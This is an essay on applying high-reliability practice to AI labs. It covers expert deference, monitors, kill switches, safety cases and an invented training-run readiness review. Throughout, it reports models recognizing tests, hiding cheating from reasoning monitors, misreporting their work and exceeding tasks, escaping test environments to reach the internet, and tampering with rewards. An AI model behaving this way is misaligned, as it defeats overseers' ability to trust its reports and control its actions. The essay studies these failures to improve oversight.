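Newer models have also said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, voiced this suspicion in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Apollo Research looked briefly at Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found nothing egregious, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much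 about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic later found that, on two of the 1,266 questions in a web research test, the same model had worked out which published test it was taking and found the answers.

None of this proves that the models were hiding bad intentions. Tests often look artificial, and a model's remark to that effect may be right. Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did with real computers in Anthropic's hacking tests. That error was at least as dangerous as mistaking a simulation for the real thing.

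Labs can monitor their models in a way that a bank cannot monitor its clerks, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that an automatic monitor reading a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of its cheating on coding tasks, against 60 percent for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers also trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating and its reasoning revealed less of the cheating. Even without such training, the written reasoning is incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic tested models on questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

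A lab can damage this source of information by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring process in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The effect on the model is hard to measure, but an ordinary operational lapse weakened a safeguard against failures that come from a system searching for gaps. Better checks on the training software could have caught the error.

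High-reliability organizations learn from near misses because near misses and accidents usually have the same causes, and luck determines which one happens, as it did for the two airliners near Dulles. When a system searches for gaps, its near misses are the attempts that the defenses caught. Attempts that succeed may look quite different and may go unrecorded. If the lab then trains the model against everything its monitors catch, the model's remaining faults may be the ones the monitors cannot detect.

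A lab can reduce this problem by keeping some of its monitors out of training, so that they remain an independent check. A separate team can also stage violations without warning the staff who watch for them, then count how many the staff catch. Catching 45 of 50 would be a rough measure of the lab's defenses, but only against violations the team was able to imagine.

Nuclear sites have long run similar tests, in which mock attackers try to break in and the guards always know when an exercise is under way. Bunn thinks this makes the exercises less realistic but still considers them enormously valuable, because they expose weaknesses that the sites can repair. Tests of a model can be useful in the same way even if the model recognizes them, since they can still reveal failures for the lab to fix, although a pass proves little.

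## Deferring to experts who disagree

When a test result is ambiguous, someone at a lab has to decide what it means and whether the work should go on. Under the fifth habit, deference to expertise, whoever knows most about the problem makes that decision, and authority returns to the usual managers once the trouble is over. Dietterich adds that staff report an anomaly throughout the organization instead of up a fixed reporting line, hoping to reach someone with the right knowledge. The habit works only if people can tell who has that knowledge.

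### Authority on a carrier deck

La Porte and Consolini's account of an aircraft carrier implies that the crew defers to expertise most when flight operations are busy, because rank settles routine matters and scripted procedures cover the emergencies the crew can foresee. Rochlin and colleagues saw similar deference in planning. Officers from many units debated the next day's flights in person and by phone, and a superior stepped in only in the rare cases when they couldn't agree.

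Once aircraft are moving, events happen too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor is obliged to stop flight operations if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticize his judgment afterward, but they don't punish him for being wrong.

Aircraft carrier landings show why deferring to experts works. For each landing, crews in separate compartments adjust the four machines that control the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight, while as many as a dozen people listen in. A wrong setting can pull the hook off the aircraft or let it roll into the sea. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. These sailors know one kind of machine very well, and they find out within seconds whether they set it correctly. Everyone around them can see who is good at it.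 A young officer outranks the chief petty officer who teaches him, but both know that the chief understands the machinery better.

The habit of deferring to experts did not extend to every decision about the ship. Roberts thought the navigation bridge, which ran on more traditional lines, would benefit from similar rules. The Navy also cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, so its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew managed, but the researchers could see that the risks were higher. The people who knew most about the crew's readiness evidently had not set the schedule. A lab's decision to release a model is more like setting that schedule than like landing an aircraft.

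### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an experienced person's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing that confident judgments are often wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often right. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed, concluding that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback.

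Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although they could not at first explain how. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and when Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions over many years, the experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. An earlier review that the two psychologists cite found real expertise among test pilots and poor performance among intelligence analysts.

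An expert's confidence is little help in telling these cases apart. When Kahneman was in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People who are skilled at one task may also be poor at another that looks similar, and neither they nor observers can easily tell where their skill ends.

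AI safety largely fails to meet these conditions. Engineers who train models learn quickly whether a run has crashed or the loss is falling, but nobody who judges whether a future model would turn on its developers has seen that happen. Some of the available feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands, and so spread the disease himself. A researcher who trains a model until monitors stop flagging it, and then treats the lack of flags as proof that the training worked, makes a similar mistake.

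Acting on a warning can also prevent an organization from learning whether the warning was right. A sailor who stops flight operations can check whether there was a wrench on the deck, but a lab that cancels a release never finds out what the model would have done.

One objection is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but experts also reason. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. None had practice with atomic explosions, but other physicists could check the calculation against a well-tested theory. AI researchers can check each other's arguments too, but have no comparable theory to check them against.

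### How far apart the estimates are

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, estimated a chance of about 50 percent that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Financial Express reported this alongside a warning from Anthropic of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. It also reported that critics consider such claims unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them.

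Surveys give lower figures, but the answers depend a lot on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

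Their forecasts of timing were just as unstable. Together, the respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the previous year's survey. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a date of 2116. Public statements vary widely too. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that very powerful AI might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since a powerful system could exist for years before it changed society much.

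None of this shows that the high estimates are wrong. Experts who say the danger is negligible lack the same feedback, so a lab has no more reason to defer to them than to the experts who give high estimates.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who study expertise usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. This works for fire captains because other firefighters have seen them at the same fires. But at a lab, several professions each see a different problem in the same model. Alignment researchers study the model's goals, and capability engineers know how it responds to training. Security staff know how break-ins happen. Social scientists such as Vaughan know how organizations come to accept danger. Robinson would add safety engineers from nuclear power and aviation, who know how to run hazardous work but have no experience with large models.

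A lab can easily defer to the wrong kind of expert. The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the June alert made a reasonable judgment about that one alert, but an alignment researcher might have seen sooner why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read this literature, but we can't tell which from the survey. The experts also have personal interests, since a capability engineer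 may own shares in the company and a safety researcher's career depends on the problem being serious.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of how a lab uses its experts. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

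Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Rai attributes it to the company and names no person or committee. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. But the framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it may not have applied to a decision about a model that misreports its work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

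Outsiders also don't know what standard a model had to meet for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17 with the next model in the series. According to the passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the shelved model, but outsiders can't compare them because OpenAI has released results for only one of the two.

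### Deferring on narrow questions

A lab could defer to experts only where they get the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. The table sorts some of a lab's questions by whether experts get that feedback.

| Question | How soon the answer arrives | Who has had the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Can this test network reach the internet? | Within hours | Security staff |
| Will the training run reach the predicted loss? | Within weeks | Capability engineers |
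| Do the monitors catch staged violations? | Within days | Teams that stage them |
| Do people who approve an agent's requests actually read them? | Within weeks | Social scientists |
| Would the model behave well if nobody could stop it? | Perhaps too late | Nobody |

On the first four questions, an expert's mistake usually does little harm if the lab checks the answer before relying on it. In 2026, Anthropic and its testing partner relied on a wrong answer to the first question, which led to three break-ins.

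Answers to narrow questions do not settle whether to release a model, however. Someone still has to make that judgment, and the lab may be tempted to ask whoever did well on the narrow questions. Kahneman and Klein warn that skilled people become overconfident this way, because success at one task makes them feel able to do the next.

### Many rights to stop

A lab could also let several kinds of expert stop work, but let none of them restart it or approve a release alone. The lab would then not have to decide which expert is right. Noticing that something is wrong also takes less skill than predicting the future, and Kahneman and Klein count recognizing an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise.

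Letting any one of several experts stop a release also causes more false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, and an expert spots half of the dangerous ones but also objects to 5 percent of the safe ones. One such expert stops 10 dangerous releases and 49 safe ones. Five of them, judging independently, stop about 19 dangerous releases and 222 safe ones. The lab prevents about nine more dangerous releases but needlessly delays 173 more safe ones, or roughly 18 for each dangerous release prevented. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about 18 times as much damage as a delay. If the five all rely on the same tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers and the lab will gain less.

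A mistaken stop does little harm during a training run, but it does more once customers depend on the model or when a rival is six weeks behind. An expert with a permanent veto could also hold up the whole company through one bad judgment. To limit this, a stop could expire after a week unless a second group renewed it.

Requiring agreement to restart may be the more valuable half of the rule. If OpenAI had needed an alignment researcher's agreement as well as the security team's before it resumed its hacking tests in July, somebody would have had to ask what the agents' messages were for. The researcher might still have agreed.

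People also have to be willing to use that right. The engineers at Thiokol went quiet the night before the Challenger launch once their managers took a position. Klein's premortem is a quick way to draw out objections earlier. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Nobody has to accuse a colleague of being wrong, and if the fears turn out to be groundless, the team has lost less than an hour.

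### Outside evaluators with access

Outside experts have less to lose by objecting, but they know only what the lab shows them. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, through an API and under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary METR published. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, so even skilled evaluators may be unable to give a lab one clear answer to defer to.

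In a trial of embedded evaluation from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI, where they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

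On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, and METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will have six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings.

The terms are better than the summer's on redactions. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for one just because a finding is unfavorable. But Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists gaps in the employee-level access Altman had promised. The evaluators cannot read internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.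 None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assignment is narrower. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

If embedded evaluators miss a danger, a lab may be worse off than with no evaluation at all, because their reputation for independence will reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. If they are right, the lab can still overrule them. A right to stop work would fix that, but it would also make their false alarms expensive for the company. The main drawback of embedding evaluators so far is the risk to trade secrets. Independence is also hard to keep. Apollo has published research jointly with OpenAI, and Zvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.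 Few people outside the labs know enough to do this job, and many of those who do have worked with a lab.

### Scoring past predictions

If nobody can agree on who the experts are, a lab could have each group write down its predictions before every test of a new model, then score them against the results. This would take a few hours per model and soon produce hundreds of scored predictions.

These scores measure skill at short-range forecasting, which may not be the skill the lab needs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records to predict near-term events and long-term catastrophes. When it scored the near-term answers in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The generalists had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad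 by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who did better on the near-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about the chance of catastrophe, so the scores could not settle the disagreement about that risk.

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would favor someone who said 1 percent over someone who said 50 percent by only about two to one, because the second person also gave survival a 50 percent chance. It would favor the first person over someone who said 10 percent by only 1.1 to one.

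A lab that relied on scores alone could also ignore someone who had a poor record on ordinary tests but was the first to notice something new. On an aircraft carrier, the crew stops when even the most junior sailor calls a halt, whatever his record. Scores are a reasonable guide to whose forecasts to plan around, but they shouldn't determine who may stop the work.

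## High reliability for a lab's operations but not its research

A lab's experts get answers to some questions within hours, and to others perhaps never. This suggests a compromise. The lab could apply the standards of a high-reliability organization to work that resembles known hazardous operations, such as guarding passwords and switching off agents, and govern its research by other means. The Berkeley researchers offer a loose precedent, since they studied flight operations rather than whole ships. Robinson's position is close to this. He wants the discipline of a nuclear plant, but in an interview that Zvi quotes, he called alignment a science problem because "we don't know how" to solve it.

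### Sorting a lab's functions

Three tests help decide whether high-reliability methods suit a process. The first is whether staff understand the process, meaning they can say beforehand what each step will do and can recognize a mistake. The second is whether they have done much the same thing many times. The third is whether they would learn of a failure within hours or days.

| Function | Understood? | Repeated? | Failure quickly visible? | Side |
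|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Daily | Not always, since a thief leaves the original in place | Operations |
| Isolating test environments | Yes | Thousands of runs | Only if someone checks | Operations |
| Credentials and network access | Yes | Constantly | Only if someone reads the logs | Operations |
| Incident response | Mostly | Rarely, but staff can drill | Usually | Operations |
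| Emergency shutdown | Yes | Rarely, but staff can drill | Within minutes | Operations |
| Monitoring agents | Partly | Constantly | False alarms are, misses are not | Mostly operations |
| Release approval | The procedure is, the judgment is not | Every few weeks | Sometimes after months | Split |
| Training-run design | Partly | A few large runs a year | Often late | Mostly research |
| Judging whether a model is aligned | No | Each model differs | Perhaps never | Research |

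Failures in most of a lab's operational functions are hard to detect. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office complained that the first of its break-ins went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would have caught it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer lapse. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, even though running a filter is among a lab's most routine tasks.

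A lab could send a forbidden request through every route to its models each morning to check that the filter blocks it. It could also stage a theft of weights to see whether security staff notice. Emergency shutdowns are rare, but staff can practice them in drills. However, staff can't learn from checks or drills why a model behaves as it does, so whether they understand the work should usually decide whether high-reliability methods suit it.

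Some functions combine research and operations. Deciding whether a model is fit for release is partly a research judgment, but checking that no one skipped a required test is procedural. In training, deciding what to reward is research, while checking that an agent can solve each exercise without cheating is closer to inspecting parts in a factory.

### Containment, monitoring and shutdown

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. It has since added a program that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

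Anthropic also asked its outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task is solvable, and to state limits as instructions. If someone has left an internet connection open, a statement that there is no connection is false, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

Anthropic had begun tightening other operations in April, before it knew of the break-ins. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes covered weights, credentials and network access, but Anthropic said they missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

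Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from Anthropic. When it searched the records of recent internal tests run with its own containment software, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find setup errors that models had used. The company has not said how many tests it searched or how often the new program has intervened.

OpenAI's measures have been tested more severely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, describes a network designed so that one compromised part could not by itself give a model internet access. The company required monitoring of every reinforcement learning run in which its more capable models use tools, and this monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs themselves. Staff were expected to pause the work if they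 could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

The 30-minute rule appears to have covered the September run in which an agent got onto the internet, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. So the monitoring raised an alert, but the people on call either did not know the rule for responding to it or were not convinced by it.

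OpenAI has since tried to take that decision away from them. In November it announced Control Room, a service that must approve every request a research job makes to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, and that the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds after a person or a monitoring system cancels its number. If Control Room fails, every request is refused until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model can order a stop without waiting for a person, and OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system.

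Of the reforms, this one most resembles the equipment of a nuclear plant, and it deals directly with what went wrong in September. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of it, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or done so by mistake. The switch also cuts off the model without ending the job's other processes, so a program that an agent had already started might keep running.

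Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and that the models had no internet connection when it resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI made training without an internet connection its general practice for frontier models and said that it has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the gaps first.

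OpenAI has also tested its monitors. In July it replayed a small set of situations in which its long-horizon model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes further tests in October, some of them against agents trying to evade or disable the monitors. The tests are sensible, but OpenAI designed, ran and graded them itself.

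OpenAI now has an incident-response framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior, which its *Safety Systems* page lists along with six initial reports. Six reports are a modest start for a company that has notified more than 100 organizations, although one report may cover many incidents.

### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, applies the idea earlier, during training. It proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody can predict.

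The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several guidelines that are plainly operational, such as attacking the test environment with partly trained versions of the model and storing agents' records where nobody can rewrite them. Others concern the model itself. For example, staff would track how often it recognizes that someone is testing it, and a high enough rate would block the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not govern employees' or customers' use of the model.

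*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior people would review each safety case, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's guidelines now at least name the jobs of the people who could stop a run. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI had looked for the person at each lab with the power to pause a model and found nobody named in public documents.

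A veto is weaker when the person holding it depends on the people they may need to stop, as NASA's safety staff did before the Columbia disaster. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice president in July.

OpenAI is evidently using safety cases, because Control Room requires an approved one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The requirement doesn't show that the safety cases are any good. The run that went wrong in September had one, and its central assumption was false. The program also lost its co-leader Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, at about the time the company published the guidelines. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied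 that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that raising concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but a system of vetoes depends on people who are willing to use them.

Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that carrying out the whole list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted attempts blocked by a safeguard to count as incidents, which is a good amendment because they are near misses.

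### Other means for the research side

Anthropic's experience shows why alignment judgments shouldn't be grouped with a lab's operations. In its assessment of the summer's break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science". It has since added a hacking test with no legitimate solution to see how models respond. The test should catch this fault in future models, but staff thought of it only after the fault had appeared.

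High-reliability standards commit an organization to preventing certain events. Research governance must assume that researchers will sometimes be wrong, so it limits how much harm a mistake can do. Its methods include small planned steps, a right to stop, and outside examination of specific claims. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess four such claims: that training did not encourage a model to work against its developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. A finding against any one of these would be useful, even though four favorable findings would not prove a model aligned.

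Another approach is to set limits that apply to every lab. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proof for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as capability grows. The company left open who would enforce the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that its preferred measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between labs. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might settle some of these details.

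### A readiness review for a large training run

The following review is invented, but most of its parts come from measures that OpenAI or Anthropic has described. A lab wants to give its next model six weeks of reinforcement learning, using 2,000 exercises in which agents write and run code. Two weeks before the run starts, the research lead submits a safety case. It lists three events that must never happen during the run: an agent reaching the internet, a copy of the weights leaving the computing cluster, and an agent altering the record of its own actions. It also forecasts the model's scores on each weekly test and how often the model will cheat.

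Staff then check five things.

- The exercises: an automated reviewer reads all 2,000 and flags 200. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its exercises last spring, when it froze all changes to them for about a month. Someone who did not build the exercise examines each flag, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some flags that were correct.
- The containment: the lab's strongest existing model tries to escape from a copy of the training environment, which sits inside a second sealed one. Engineers also test each outgoing route by hand, including the system that looks up internet addresses, since that was the gap in September.
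- The monitor: a separate team stages 60 violations, and the monitor has to catch them all. A monitor that missed 5 percent of such violations would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.95^60 is about 0.046). A pass is therefore good evidence that it misses fewer than one in 20, at least of the kinds the team thought of.
- The shutdown: at three in the morning, without warning, someone orders a stop to a harmless practice job. The lab times how long the model takes to go silent, and how long it takes to kill the programs the agents have already started.
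- The way back: engineers restore an earlier saved copy of the model and resume training from it.

At the review meeting, the run needs an explicit yes from the research lead, the head of safety, the head of security and the chief scientist. The meeting begins with written objections from the staff. The research lead has to show that the run is safe, so an unanswered question counts against starting.

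In this example, the escape test shows that agents in separate exercises can all write to one shared storage service. No agent got out through it, and the research lead thinks the fix can wait. The head of security vetoes the run because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first found each other on a shared server. Engineers spend four days removing the service, then repeat the escape test, and the second meeting approves the run.

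The approval lasts one week at a time and covers 500 agents for the first two days, then 5,000. Nobody may change the exercises, the network or the monitor without repeating the check that covers them. The lab saves a copy of the model every day and keeps the agents off the internet throughout. It has also agreed beforehand on what will halt the run.

| Trigger | What happens | Who can restart the run |
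|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches any outside address | Automatic stop | All four reviewers, after a new safety case |
| The monitor, the records or the stop service fails | Automatic stop | Head of security, once it is repaired |
| Nobody acknowledges a top-priority alert within 10 minutes | Automatic pause | The person on call and a safety researcher |
| Nobody shows within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Automatic pause | Head of safety and head of security |
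| Cheating exceeds twice the forecast | Pause at the weekly test | Research lead and head of safety |
| The model recognizes tests more often than the agreed limit | Pause at the weekly test | Head of safety |
| Anyone on the staff calls a halt | Immediate pause | The person on call and a safety researcher |

On day 21 the model cheats on 5 percent of the test exercises, against a forecast of 2 percent, and the lab pauses the run. From its records, the lab finds that the rise began on day 18 and came from 11 exercises with a flaw that the reviewer had missed. It removes the exercises, returns to the copy saved on day 17 and resumes on day 23. It has lost four days of training and two of investigation, or 14 percent of the schedule. In February, Anthropic similarly discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding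 excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

False alarms also delay the run. If two a day each halt it for half an hour, the six-week run loses 42 hours, about 4 percent of its time. At 20 a day, it would stand still about 42 percent of the time, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. So the lab needs to measure its false alarm rate in a small practice run, before staff face the pressure of the real one.

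The review certifies that the lab did what it said it would. Whether the finished model is aligned is a research question, and researchers should not treat a clean run as proof that it is.

### When research and operations share machines

One objection is that no line between operations and research exists inside a real lab. Researchers and engineers use the same computers and agents, and an experiment can change both. The Hugging Face attack began on a shared software server, which nobody would have classed as research.

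In an experiment described in its August post, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed exercises from its own collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not behave nearly as badly. A lab that treats checking exercises as a research chore can therefore create the misalignment its researchers are trying to understand.

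The best reply is that a lab can attach the rules to machines and permissions instead of departments. Anyone who runs a frontier model with tools then has to follow the operating rules, whether for a product or an experiment. Control Room works this way. OpenAI put the stop switch in the software that runs the models because that software has fewer and more uniform parts, and because research code changes too often to carry a critical protection. Researchers can then change an experiment without being able to change the switch.

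This limits the problem better than an organizational chart would, but exceptions will weaken it over time. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how permission exceptions pile up and staff trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything, with each decision seeming sensible on its own. A lab could make every exception expire at the end of the run it was granted for, so that someone has to request it again.

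### When good operations hide a bad experiment

Good operations could also make a dangerous experiment look acceptable. A reviewer who sees a sealed network, a tested monitor and a working off switch may approve a run that nobody should attempt. Zvi reports meeting people at Anthropic who expect to muddle through because they are better at "operational excellence" than other labs.

OpenAI's November account suggests that this would matter most after training. During training, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, which a lab can run reliably, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Once employees and customers use the model, it gets wider access to the internet and to other people's systems. Those protections are then weaker, and OpenAI depends more on alignment, which nobody knows how to check.

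A lab can limit the false confidence by having operations staff and researchers sign separate statements in the same document. Operations staff would certify only that the containment holds against a model of a stated ability, and the certificate would lapse if a test showed the new model to be more capable. Researchers would state what they do not know about the model. This helps only if reviewers sometimes refuse a run even when its operations are in perfect order. If they never do, the objection holds for that lab. Even then, worse operations would not improve anyone's judgment of the experiment, and they would cause more accidents.

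### When agents do the operating work

The people at the Berkeley sites knew their equipment well. At an AI lab, agents now write much of the code that runs the equipment, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Staff might then no longer understand the parts of the lab that they had understood well enough for high reliability.

The Oxford and SaferAI analysis describes how this could happen. An agent gives a reviewer its code and an explanation of what the code does, and the reviewer tends to accept the explanation. Over months, people come to judge later work by the agent's code and tests, so the agent's blind spots end up in the tests meant to catch them. A new model also behaves differently as soon as it is installed, while the monitor is still looking for the old model's faults.

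Labs can delegate tasks whose results someone can check independently. An agent may rewrite the network rules if a separate test, which the agent can't edit, then checks whether anything can get out of the network. Reviewers can read the code before they see the agent's explanation of it. The lab can give operating work to an older model whose faults it knows, and keep the newest model off that work until the lab has updated the monitor. People should keep the power to restart work after a halt, and should practice running the essential systems without agents, as pilots practice flying by hand.

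All of this takes human time, which is scarce. As of June, people at Anthropic reviewed about 30 summaries a week of findings from its monitoring of internal coding agents. The company has also said that by spring it was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. A lab that wants to keep understanding its own operations would have to limit its agents to the speed at which people can check their work, which would remove part of the reason for using them.
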